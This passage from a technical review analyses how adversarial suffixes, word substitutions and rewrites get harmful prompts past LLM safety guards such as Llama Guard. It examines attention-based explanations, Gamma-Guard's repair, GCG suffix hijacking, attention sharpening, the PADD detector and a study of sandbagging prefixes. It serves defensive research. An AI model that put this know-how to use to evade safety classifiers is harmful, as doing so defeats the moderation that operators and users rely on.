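They tested the measure on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each layer, they set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Removing the tokens ranked highest by contribution weights did the most damage, and removing those ranked highest by raw attention weights did the least. They excluded sink tokens from the comparison because removing them does disproportionate damage.

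Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found that the vectors of sink tokens tend to point against those of other tokens, so a sink can weaken the information that a head gathers from the rest of the text. If an alteration changes the weight on the sink, the output may change even if the weights on the other tokens stay in the same proportion to one another.

Both measures show how much a token contributes to the output of a head or layer, but not whether that output pushed the classifier's verdict towards "safe" or "unsafe".

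### Attention rollout

The readout position can also receive information indirectly. A middle layer might copy information about a harmful word into a later token's hidden state, and the readout position might then attend only to that token. The readout position's attention map would show almost no weight on the harmful word.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such paths. Rollout averages the heads in each layer and then multiplies the layers' maps together. Because each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, half of each position's weight stays with the position itself:

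```
Aₗ = 0.5 · Wₗ + 0.5 · I
Rₗ = Aₗ · Rₗ₋₁,   with R₁ = A₁
```

W is the averaged attention map, I is the identity matrix, and R is the estimated share of each input token at each position. Suppose position b has a weight of 0.5 on the harmful token in layer 1, the readout position has a weight of 0.6 on b in layer 2, and the readout position never attends to the harmful token directly. The readout position's raw weight on the harmful token is then 0, but rollout gives that token a share of (0.5 × 0.6) × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.075.

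Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small encoder trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage almost disappeared on a larger model, DistilBERT, trained to classify sentiment. They used gradients to measure each word's importance in that model, and the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

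Rollout is harder to use on generative guards. Each token in a causal decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so rollout favours early tokens. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. The first token also acts as an attention sink, which probably makes the bias worse because rollout carries the extra weight through every layer.

Rollout also shares the problem of averaging over heads, and it ignores both the value vectors and the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention could spread information, not how the hidden states change. Rollout doesn't show which label a token supports either, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. For a guard, a high rollout score on the word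 "kill" would be compatible with either verdict.

### The shape of the whole map

The measures so far follow particular tokens or groups of tokens. Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Vulnerability*, instead summarised the overall shape of attention maps with persistent homology, a method that records clusters and loops at different scales. They studied six small language models: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ELECTRA, DistilGPT2 and CodeBERT.

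The clean inputs were Yelp reviews and descriptions of programming problems. The attacked inputs were the same kinds of text with a prefix added. Some prefixes were meant to make a model perform badly on purpose (sandbagging), and others imitated malicious code or instructions (code injection). The method specifies 20 samples per condition, though some sandbagging results use 50.

Tsai and colleagues averaged the heads of one layer, usually the sixth, and rescaled the weights to run from 0 to 1. They then turned attention into distance, so that tokens with strong attention between them were close together:

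```
D(i, j) = 1 − ( A(i, j) + A(j, i) ) / 2
```

The method connects every pair of tokens whose distance is below a threshold and gradually raises the threshold. A chain of connected tokens may close into a loop with a gap in the middle. As the threshold rises further, new connections fill the gap and the loop disappears. A Betti-1 curve plots the number of loops at each threshold.

Under sandbagging prefixes, loops disappeared sooner after they formed, and the Betti-1 curve peaked at a lower threshold, about 0.011 instead of 0.013. Under code injection, the points at which loops formed and disappeared clustered more tightly. Tsai and colleagues used the bottleneck distance to measure how much the loops of attacked texts differed from those of clean ones. For code injection, the average distance was 0.0048 in BERT, 0.0061 in RoBERTa and 0.0092 in CodeBERT. It is hard to say whether these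 values are large, because they don't report the distance between clean texts and the same texts with a neutral prefix.

They interpret the results as "topological compression", meaning that attacks make the attention pattern simpler. The term comes from *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, which studied the internal representations of larger models, not their attention maps. The new results only partly fit the term, because the Betti-1 curve peaked earlier under sandbagging but also peaked higher, meaning that more loops existed at once.

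The study also provides little evidence about why guards fail. None of the six models was a safety classifier, so there were no verdicts or changes in verdict to explain. Five of the six are encoders that don't write replies, and the study labels its examples of model outputs as illustrative, not actual. It therefore can't show that a larger change in shape goes with a more successful attack.

Length is an equally serious problem. Every attacked input had a prefix, which made it longer than its clean counterpart. More tokens allow more loops, which could explain the higher peak, and they also lower the average attention weight. The study had no control insertion, so it can't separate these effects from those of the attack.

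Tsai and colleagues state that the distance between tokens has to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two tokens can't exceed the distance through a third. Defining distance as one minus attention doesn't guarantee this. Suppose tokens a and c each have an attention weight of 0.65 with token b, averaged over both directions, but none with each other. The distance from a to c is 1, while the route through b is only 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70. The software can still count loops in a table of such distances, but the counts no longer describe the shape of an ordinary geometric space.

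The reported thresholds are also surprisingly low. Most attention weights in a long text are close to 0, so most distances (one minus attention) should be close to 1. A loop at a threshold of 0.01 would need at least four tokens, each exchanging almost the maximum weight with two neighbours in both directions. Thresholds of 0.011 and 0.013 look more like attention weights than distances. The average weight is 0.013 in a text of 77 tokens and 0.011 in one of 91, and a prefix could account for the 14 extra tokens. This is only a conjecture and would need to be checked against the code.

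In a companion study, Tang, Liu and colleagues, members of the same team, analysed attention maps after replacing words with synonyms instead of adding the prefix. Replacing words changes the length much less.

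## What attention maps showed in Llama Guard

In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drew attention maps for Llama Guard and used them to design a repair. In their opening example, the guard flags a list of swear words but passes the same list when ten meaningless word fragments follow it. They argue that the added text disturbs the embeddings, the disturbance grows from layer to layer, and the guard's attention ends up spread too thinly to pick out the harmful words. The repaired guard withstood most of their attacks, but this doesn't settle whether their explanation is right, because the repair could have worked for other reasons.

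### The evidence for the diagnosis

Lv and colleagues altered texts by adding suffixes, replacing words and rewriting sentences, then ran the originals and altered copies through Llama Guard. Their main plots use XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound alarming.

The first plots use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. This lets researchers plot vectors with thousands of entries in three dimensions. At layer 0, which holds the embeddings before any attention, the altered texts already lay apart from the originals. The gap was wider at layer 32, the last layer.

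The gap at layer 0 is weak evidence about the error. Different tokens have different embeddings, so a harmless sentence about the weather would also have moved the points. The embedding at the readout position can't have moved, because Llama Guard's template puts the same final token there in both runs. The wider gap at layer 32 is more interesting, but hidden states tend to get longer with depth because every layer adds to them, and longer vectors lie further apart even if the angle between them stays the same. Lv and colleagues report no comparison with neutral edits or with altered prompts that the guard still caught.

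The next plots show how the verdict changes across the layers. Lv and colleagues applied the guard's final output step to the hidden states after each layer (a method known as the logit lens) and converted the results into probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". The curves for an original prompt and its altered copy were indistinguishable through layer 27 and diverged in the last five layers. Lv and colleagues therefore concluded that a defence should act before layer 27, ideally at the embeddings.

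That conclusion assumes the early probabilities are meaningful. The output step was trained only on the last layer's hidden states, so at layer 10 it may give meaningless probabilities for both texts, and two meaningless curves can look alike even if the hidden states differ. The first set of plots suggests that the hidden states do differ, since the altered texts are already separate in the earliest layers. The curves show when the output step can read the verdict, which may be many layers after the alteration caused the error. They are equally compatible with a cause inside the last five layers, such as an MLP that reacts to the suffix.

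The attention heat maps have a column for each layer and a row for each token position, and the colour shows how much attention the output gives to that token. Attention is concentrated on a few key tokens in the original text and is more spread out in the altered text.

The maps have one column per layer, so they presumably show averages over the 32 heads, and opposite shifts in different heads could cancel out. Lv and colleagues acknowledge in the caption that the main figure's axis labels are too small to read, so a reader can't check which tokens lost attention weight. The maps are single examples. Lv and colleagues give no statistic across all pairs, such as entropy or the share of attention on the harmful words, and no map for neutral text of the same length.

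Without that control, some of the diffuseness could come from the added tokens diluting attention. But dilution is unlikely to explain most of the errors. Replacing words adds little text, yet it caused Llama Guard 3 errors slightly more often than suffixes did on BeaverTails, a set of chat replies with human safety labels.

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models on 100 plainly unsafe prompts, using an automated search to find the most damaging suffix. Adding a single token got 54 of the 100 prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B, and adding four got all 100 through. In a head that spreads its attention evenly over 200 tokens, one more token would lower the weight on each of the others by only 0.5%, so the added token must do something besides lengthening the prompt. It may draw a large weight to itself, or its value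 vector may push the verdict towards "safe", an effect that a heat map would not show.

### How the repair works

The repair has three parts, and the guard's original weights stay frozen throughout. The first part is an adapter, a small network that adjusts each token's embedding before it enters the first layer:

```
Δ(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)
x̃    = x + γ · Δ(x)
```

Here x is the embedding, which has 4,096 entries. W₁ compresses it to 512 entries, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ expands the result back to 4,096. The gate γ starts at or very near zero, so the guard initially behaves as it did without the adapter, and training can then open the gate. The adapter has about 4.2 million weights, roughly 0.05% of an 8-billion-parameter guard.

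Lv and colleagues argue that this design suppresses noise. Suppose an alteration shifts an embedding by a small amount ε. To a first approximation, the shift after the adapter is

```
ε + γJε = (I + γJ)ε
```

where J describes how Δ responds to small changes in x. They reason that the shift shrinks because γ is below 1 and the narrow middle of the adapter limits J. But if γJ is small, the adapter passes ε on almost unchanged. To cancel the shift, it would have to learn a γJ close to −I in the directions of the noise. Training might produce that, but the design does not guarantee it. Replacing a word also isn't a small shift, because the new token's embedding can be a very different vector.

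The adapter is also limited because it processes one embedding at a time. It adjusts a token the same way wherever the token appears, so it can't distinguish words in the original request from words in an attack. It could learn to move a rare synonym's embedding closer to that of the common word, but a few hundred training examples cover few synonyms.

The second part is a correction that the model adds to the attention scores in selected layers:

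```
M = tanh(h · W)
corrected weights = softmax( QKᵀ / √d + M )
```

The matrix h contains the adapter's internal features for each position, and W is a learned matrix for that layer. Because tanh gives values between −1 and 1, the correction can raise or lower any score by at most 1. In the earlier dilution example, where six added tokens cut the harmful token's weight from 0.71 to 0.45, raising that token's score by 1 and lowering the other nine by 1 would increase its weight to 0.86. The opposite correction would cut it to 0.10.

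W has one column for each token position, so the correction depends on a token's position as well as its content. If attacks in the training data usually come at the end of the text, the module could learn to discount the end, whatever it contains. This would work well against suffixes in the test set, but an attacker could evade it by putting the same text elsewhere.

The third part is a low-pass filter on the hidden states of the first few layers. It appears to treat them as a signal that runs along the text, and it removes the components that change fastest from one token to the next, where Lv and colleagues expect the adversarial noise to be. However, a single harmful word in an ordinary sentence is also a fast change. Such a filter would also mix information from all positions, so a suffix could alter the hidden states of earlier words, which Llama Guard's causal attention normally prevents.

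### Results under attack

Lv and colleagues trained the additions on 600 texts, half original and half altered. They tested two 8-billion-parameter guards, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, with texts from BeaverTails, XSTest and AdvBench (a collection of harmful requests). Of the 12 attack methods, two add suffixes, seven replace words and three rewrite sentences. Each accuracy figure comes from 100 examples. For comparison, they rebuilt STShield, a defence other researchers designed for chat models.

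Averaging their results over the 12 attacks gives these figures:

| Dataset | Guard | No defence | STShield | Gamma-Guard | Gamma-Guard, unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 72.2% | 94.2% | 92% |
| BeaverTails | Llama Guard 2 | 5.2% | 69.7% | 95.1% | 94% |
| XSTest | Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | 69.6% | 92.3% | 92% |
| XSTest | Llama Guard 2 | 14.8% | 68.5% | 84.4% | 94% |
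| AdvBench | Llama Guard 3 | 22.2% | 69.1% | 86.8% | 92% |
| AdvBench | Llama Guard 2 | 1.0% | 70.1% | 77.8% | 94% |

Some claims in the paper's text do not match its table. The text says the undefended guards scored 3% or less, but in the table Llama Guard 3 scored about 22% on AdvBench and Llama Guard 2 about 15% on XSTest. Across all three datasets, Gamma-Guard raised Llama Guard 3's average from 9% to 91%, a gain of 82 percentage points, not the 90 in the abstract. The text also gives Llama Guard 2's averages as 84.4% on BeaverTails and 77.8% on XSTest, but these are its results for XSTest and AdvBench. These errors do not change the main finding that Gamma-Guard was far more accurate than the undefended guards on these attacks.

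Llama Guard 3 did worst on AdvBench prompts altered by sentence rewriting, where its accuracy was 80%, 73% and 66% under the three methods. On XSTest, its accuracy was at least 90% under the same methods, so rewriting was not a consistent weakness.

All three rewriting methods reduced the undefended Llama Guard 3's score to 0% on every dataset, which is surprisingly low. When Bassani and Sanchez rewrote 100 unsafe prompts by hand in euphemistic language, Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 32. When they put one typing error in each keyword, it missed at most 13 with any one of five kinds of error, and 20 if the attacker could choose the most effective kind for each prompt. Different prompts and alterations may explain the gap, but a score of exactly 0% could also mean that Lv and colleagues kept only the attacks that had worked.

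Many of these attack methods search for wording that fools one particular model. Lv and colleagues don't say whether they ran the search again on the repaired guards or reused texts that had fooled the original ones. If they reused them, almost any change to the guard might have made some of the attacks fail, even one unrelated to attention. An attacker who could query the repaired guard might also find new wording that fools it.

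It is also unclear whether the 600 training texts were separate from the test texts. Both sets came from the same three datasets and covered the same three families of attacks. Young recommends testing guards on new prompts that do not come from public benchmarks. A useful test here would also leave one family of attacks out of training, to see whether the repair works on types of alteration that the training texts did not include.

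### Why the unaltered score was 100%

The undefended guards scored 100% on the unaltered texts from all three datasets, and Gamma-Guard lowered this to 92% for Llama Guard 3 and 94% for Llama Guard 2. The perfect starting score mostly reflects how Lv and colleagues chose the labels. They accepted a label only if Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check all agreed, so any text that Llama Guard 3 had misjudged would have dropped out. Pinneri and Louizos used BeaverTails' own human labels and measured Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy at 72.5%.

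Choosing texts that the guard already judges correctly suits a study of flips, but it is a poor way to measure how the repair affects accuracy, because the score could only fall. On a normal sample, the repair might also have corrected some errors, or it might have caused more errors on difficult texts that the selection removed. The label rule doesn't fully explain Llama Guard 2's perfect score, since that model's verdicts didn't count toward the labels. Perhaps the texts on which all three judges agreed were easy.

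### What the ablation adds

An ablation removes or varies one part of a system to see how much it contributes. In this one, Lv and colleagues kept the embedding adapter and varied how often they inserted the attention correction, testing Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails with five of the attacks. The first column comes from their main results.

| Attack | No defence | Adapter only | Correction in every layer | Every 5 layers | Every 10 | Every 15 |
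|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILGR (suffix) | 14% | 70% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| GCG (suffix) | 18% | 72% | 94% | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| TF (word replacement) | 0% | 66% | 98% | 98% | 86% | 94% |
| PWWS (word replacement) | 0% | 66% | 98% | 98% | 94% | 86% |
| GT (word replacement) | 0% | 58% | 94% | 96% | 90% | 94% |
| Unaltered text | 100% | 94% | 90% | 92% | 90% | 90% |

The average over the five attacks is 6.4% without a defence, 66.4% with the adapter alone and 96.8% with an attention correction added every five layers. The adapter alone therefore produced about two thirds of the total gain. If diffuse attention were the main cause of the errors, correcting attention would probably have produced a larger share. The adapter may still have helped attention indirectly, since queries and keys depend on the embeddings, but no measurement shows that it did.

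The remaining gain of about 30 points is too large to be due to chance with 100 examples per attack. The best interval is less certain. Lv and colleagues prefer correcting every five layers, but this averaged only 0.4 points higher than correcting every layer, and the results for every 10 and every 15 layers differ by 0.8 points. Accuracy on the GT attack was 96% in the ablation but 90% in the main experiment, which probably also used an interval of five, so differences of a few points may be noise. Even at an interval of 15, which corrects only two or three of the 32 layers, average accuracy was 92.4%.

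The ablation doesn't vary the low-pass filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. It also doesn't include a version with more trainable weights but no attention correction. For texts of up to 1,024 tokens, each correction would have about half a million weights, and seven would nearly double the number of trainable weights. A fair comparison would add the same number of weights to the MLPs instead. If that raised accuracy just as much, there would be no reason to credit attention in particular.

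### From a working repair to a cause

Lv and colleagues could reasonably answer the objection about extra weights by noting that the correction affects the verdict only by changing attention scores. The extra 30 points must therefore have come through attention, unless the adapter also learned something different when it trained alongside the correction. The result also held across several kinds of attack, so it doesn't depend on a single lucky example.

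This is evidence that changing attention can correct many verdicts, but not that a change in attention caused the errors. Suppose a suffix leaves attention normal but fools the guard through an MLP in layer 30, which adds a large contribution towards "safe". Giving more attention to the harmful words could still restore the correct verdict by adding an even larger contribution towards "unsafe".

Researchers could check this by measuring attention on the harmful words in three runs: the original text, the altered text, and the altered text in the repaired guard. If the explanation is right, attention should fall in the second run and recover in the third. If the repaired guard caught the altered prompts without that recovery, it must have learned another way to detect them. Lv and colleagues report no such measurements. A stricter test, which needs no training, would be to copy the attention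 weights from the original run into the altered one, a form of activation patching, and see whether the verdict changes back.

Training can also make guards more consistent without a diagnosis of their attention. Pinneri and Louizos used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, to train guards to give every paraphrase of a reply a similar score. Llama Guard 3 8B's flip rate, averaged over replies it had originally scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe, fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. Its accuracy on BeaverTails rose by two points to 74.5%. The LoRA matrices may have changed the guard's attention, but the training objective didn't include it. The two studies used different attacks and measures, so the sizes of their gains can't be compared.

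### Does the repaired guard flag any altered text?

A guard can also resist attacks by learning to treat strange text as a sign of danger, and some of Gamma-Guard's results are consistent with this. On AdvBench, the repaired Llama Guard 3 caught 92% of unaltered harmful requests but 100% of those with an adversarial suffix. If the guard had only learned to ignore the suffix, its accuracy should have been about the same in both cases. On BeaverTails, too, average accuracy was slightly higher under attack (94.2%) than on unaltered text (92%).

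Bassani and Sanchez tested this by applying the same alterations to 100 safe prompts. They found that much of the apparent robustness of IBM's Granite Guardian models came from a tendency to flag unusual text. When look-alike characters replaced letters in the keywords, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B caught all 100 unsafe prompts but also flagged 92 of the 100 safe ones. It had flagged only one of those safe prompts in their unaltered form. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10 of the altered unsafe prompts and flagged 21 of the altered safe ones.

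Lv and colleagues report a single accuracy for each attack and don't separate safe texts from unsafe ones. XSTest contains both. If their sample kept that mix, a guard that flagged every altered text could not have scored 92%, and the high XSTest results would count against the suspicion that Llama Guard does this. However, they don't report the mix in their sample. The AdvBench results can't test the suspicion, because all AdvBench requests are harmful.

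### Code and replication

Lv and colleagues promised to publish their code and data later, but the official conference record links only to the paper and a checklist, and no public repository or independent replication seems to exist. Anyone repeating the work would have to start from the printed description, which leaves important details unspecified.

The biggest problem is the training objective. As printed, it penalises any difference between the repaired guard's output and the original guard's output on the same text. On a text that fools the original guard, this would train the repaired guard to repeat the mistake. Lv and colleagues probably meant to compare the repaired guard's output on the altered text with the original guard's output on the unaltered version, which would teach the repaired guard to ignore the alteration. The code would show which comparison they used.

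The paper sets W₂ to zero at the start and allows γ to start at either zero or a tiny random number. If both start at zero, neither can change during training, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other. Starting γ at a random number avoids this. For the low-pass filter, the paper gives neither the cutoff frequency nor the number of layers, so anyone replicating the work would have to guess both.

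## Attention shifts in chat models and what carries over to guards

Most measurements of attention moving away from harmful words come from chat models, which must refuse or comply with a request. In an early example, *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) used heat maps based on the size of each word's gradient to show a chat model's focus moving from a harmful request to the text around it. Later studies measured the shift across many prompts, and two also changed the attention weights to see whether the attacks would fail. This evidence is stronger than the heat maps for Llama Guard, but a guard has a different task, so some of the results may not apply to it.

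### How a suffix takes over the final tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied GCG, one of the suffix attacks in the Gamma-Guard tests. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google, and repeated some tests on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B.

A chat template places a few fixed tokens after the user's text, and the model begins its reply from the last of them. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked these tokens from attending to the attack suffix in every layer, which made nearly all the attacks fail. Blocking the reply's opening words from attending to the suffix stopped an attack only occasionally.

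For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60% of the attacks when the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the model's reply. This suggests that the block does more than keep the model from starting with a word such as "Sure".

The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made the model comply in most cases. Those outputs include information from the whole prompt, though, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the suffix.

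To measure the suffix's share, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score for a group of tokens. It adds up the tokens' contribution weights in the layer's total attention output at the last template token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone later used contribution weights too.

One study compared GCG suffixes with random characters, irrelevant facts, formatting requests and handwritten jailbreaks, all attached to the same 30 harmful requests. In the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other suffixes. The harmless suffixes act as control insertions, provided their lengths are similar.

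The request's score fell sharply under GCG, and Ben-Tov and colleagues describe this fall as suppression of the request. Some of the fall occurs because the score measures the request's contribution relative to the whole output, which the suffix can enlarge. If the request adds a vector of length 1 to an output of length 2 in the same direction, its score is 0.5. If the suffix then doubles the output's length to 4, the score drops to 0.25 even though the request's vector hasn't changed.

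Some suffixes work on many requests and others on few. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's success rate across requests and its dominance over the final tokens in layer 20 was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The trend persisted when dominance was measured only in refused attempts, so a suffix can dominate the final tokens and still fail.

Their defence finds the largest 1% of attention weights from the template tokens to the user's text and shrinks the matching vectors to a tenth of their size. The table shows its effect on 1,500 attack prompts and on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to compare answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers.

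| Chat model | Attack success before | Attack success after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 65.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 54.3% | 52.7% |

The attack prompts used existing suffixes, not new ones found by attacking the defended model.

These experiments show that the attack depends on information flowing from the suffix to the template tokens. It is less clear whether the attack also depends on attention leaving the harmful words. Blocking a token sets its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight passes to the remaining tokens, including the harmful ones. The attack could therefore have failed because the suffix's content was gone or because the harmful words had regained attention. The defence shrinks the vectors after the softmax, so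 the harmful words gain no weight directly, yet most attacks still failed. This suggests that the suffix's content is at least part of the explanation, although the harmful words' share of the output can still rise as other contributions shrink.

### Falling attention to the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention to the harmful request in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each head, they calculated the share of the last token's attention that went to the request, both with and without the attack text, and divided the first share by the second. A ratio of 1 means the attack text did not change the share.

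On 100 harmful requests with 60-token GCG suffixes, the median ratio in Gemma 2 9B was about 0.8 with the unoptimised suffix and about 0.3 with the optimised one. The unoptimised suffix is a control insertion of the same length, so dilution explains only a small part of the fall. However, the median counts all heads equally, including those that gave the request almost no attention to begin with.

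Hu and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, which wraps the request in a longer scenario, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts invented dialogues before it. They replaced varying shares of the attack text, from 0% to 100%, with a placeholder token. As they restored more of the text, attention to the request fell and attack success rose. Restoring a scenario also restores its meaning, so the change in attention could be a side effect of whatever makes the model comply.

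Their defence, attention sharpening, divides the attention scores on the prompt by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax:

```
weight(i) ∝ exp( score(i) / T )
```

This widens the gaps between high and low scores while keeping the prompt's total attention the same. It helps the harmful words only if they already have the highest scores. The table uses the earlier dilution example, in which one harmful token scores 3 and three neutral tokens score 1 each.

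| Six added tokens | Harmful token's weight, T = 1 | Harmful token's weight, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All score 1 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Five score 1 and one scores 4 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

In the second case, sharpening moves even more attention to the attack text. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that sharpening could still stop the attack, because the model may then attend too little to the harmful request to answer it. They give no attention ratios for the sharpened models, so it is unclear which effect produced the results.

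On attack prompts selected because they had already succeeded, sharpening cut the success rate from 100% to 28% for Gemma 2, 47% for Llama 3.1, 53% for Qwen2.5 and 75% for Mistral. The average AlpacaEval score fell from 83.2 to 80.7. Sharpening probably doesn't account for the whole drop in attack success, because these models choose words partly at random and some of the prompts would probably have failed on a second try without any defence.

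In a fairer test, the attacker searched again with the defence switched on. The average attack success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Most of the improvement came from the more vulnerable models. Sharpening at T = 0.2 reduced the rate from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama 3.1.

### Attention as a warning sign

A shift in attention can predict an attack without being the reason it works. Strange text might disturb the attention weights and, separately, push the model towards complying through its MLPs. A detector based on attention would catch the attack, but restoring the original attention weights wouldn't stop it.

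Bao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PADD*, built a detector of this kind. It runs each prompt through the chat model twice, once unchanged and once after a three-sentence safety reminder. It averages the attention maps over all heads and layers, removes the reminder's columns and computes a score, J:

```
K = Σ q(i) · log( q(i) / r(i) )
H = average of | h(t) − h′(t) | over positions t
J = K / H
```

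K compares the last token's attention without the reminder (q) and with it (r). H is the average change in entropy between the two runs, where h and h′ are each position's entropy divided by its maximum. The detector flags a prompt if J exceeds a threshold.

Bao and colleagues tested four chat models on 2,000 prompts each. Average attack success was between 19% and 45% without a defence and between 0.4% and 3.0% with PADD, which wrongly flagged at most 5.2% of benign prompts. When they replaced the reminder with "####", average attack success rose from 1.8% to 21.4%. The reminder's wording may be important, but the reminder is also much longer than four symbols, so this control doesn't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of length.

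After removing the reminder's columns, PADD applies a second softmax to weights that are already between 0 and 1, which flattens them. Two weights of 0.50 and 0.01 differ by a factor of 50 before this step and by only about 1.6 after it. Dividing each weight by the row's total would have kept their proportions.

Bao and colleagues also recalibrated the threshold for Llama 3 8B five times, using 80% of the calibration data each time. Attack success averaged 2.0% and false alarms 6.7%, compared with 0.4% and 5.2% in the main results. Something besides the threshold must have differed between the two experiments, because changing only the threshold on the same test set can't raise both rates. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse.

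They suggest that successful attacks keep attention focused on a few harmful tokens, which seems to contradict attention slipping. But H measures how widely attention spreads, not which words receive it, so the detector's results don't support either account. Bao and colleagues also didn't change the attention weights to see whether the attacks would fail, so PADD is evidence that attention patterns can predict an attack, but not that they cause it.

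### Why a guard may respond differently

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) studies prompt changes that make a chat model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, even though it still interprets the request as harmful. An attack that only weakens refusal might not change a guard's verdict, because a guard has to recognise the harm but doesn't have to decide whether to help.

The relevant attention heads may also differ. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces one jailbreak to a small set of heads in the middle and later layers of chat models, where a tendency to continue the text competes with refusal. This competition does not arise in a guard that outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Even if the guard's developers started from the same language model, fine-tuning could have given those heads a different role.

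In Mou and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to only 2.1% of plain harmful requests, but it failed 43.0% of the time when asked to label replies as safe or unsafe. Half of the replies to be labeled were harmful, so random guessing would have failed 50% of the time. The model's skill at refusing did not make it a good judge, although some failures may have been refusals to give a verdict, and Llama 3 8B is not a trained guard.

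The guard's policy text also affects how much an attack can reduce attention to the original prompt. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a chat prompt of 30 tokens. Adding a 60-token suffix lowers each original token's weight by 67%. If the context also contains a 300-token policy, the same suffix lowers each weight by only 15%. The policy may contain words such as "violence" or "weapons", so researchers have to separate attention on those words from attention on the same words in the user's text.

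### Which findings should transfer

The dominance score and the attention ratio should work in any guard built on a causal decoder when measured at the readout position. But their values in chat models are a poor guide to their values in guards, because guards have a different policy, template and training.

Blocking attention to the suffix should restore most verdicts in such a guard, but this would be weak evidence about what caused the errors. In a chat model, later words of the reply can still attend to the suffix, so it was informative that blocking only the template tokens from attending to it was usually enough. A guard's verdict is normally its first output token. If no later input token can attend to the suffix, the suffix can affect the verdict only by changing the distance between the original words and the position where the verdict is read. The verdict should then be almost the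 same as it was without the suffix, whatever caused the error. Blocking attention in a few layers or heads at a time would be a better test. The original experiment would still be informative for a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

The two defences need new tests because they could make a guard worse. If a chat model pays too little attention to a harmful request, it may give a useless but harmless reply, whereas a guard may label the prompt safe. Shrinking the largest 1% of contributions could remove the influence of the harmful words themselves, and sharpening could concentrate attention on the attack text. Researchers would need to measure the verdict margin on harmful and safe prompts, both altered and unaltered.

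PADD would need at least a new threshold to work on a guard. Its thresholds already ranged from 23 for Qwen3 8B to 262 for Vicuna 13B. A guard's input also contains safety instructions from the start, so another reminder might change the guard's attention very little.

Encoder guards differ most from chat models, because a suffix can also change the hidden states of the harmful words before it. If only the classification token were blocked from attending to the suffix, the suffix could still affect the classification through those words. An equivalent experiment would have to block every original token from attending to the suffix and compare hidden states as well as attention weights.

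## When an attention map counts as an explanation

When a guard misses a harmful prompt, a heat map may show attention leaving the harmful word even though the guard failed for another reason. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether attention weights explain a classifier's output, mostly on recurrent networks, which are older and simpler than the transformers in today's guards. The results don't settle the question for guards, but the tests show what kind of evidence an explanation needs.

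### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to people, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) warns that attention maps can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a map that highlights "bomb" is a plausible explanation of an "unsafe" verdict, but it is unfaithful if the classifier reacted to the prompt's length instead. A map that highlights a comma is faithful if the comma changed the verdict, even though it looks wrong.

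*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment showing that plausible explanations can mislead. Researchers trained an image classifier on random labels, so it could not classify new images better than chance. Most of the explanation methods they tried still produced heat maps that looked much like those from a properly trained network.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions:

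- Agreement: the importance scores predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when researchers intervene on the model, for example by deleting a word.
- Validity: the model has encountered such interventions in training, so its response to them is meaningful.

Much of the dispute over attention is about whether the experiments met the validity condition.

### Jain and Wallace's experiments

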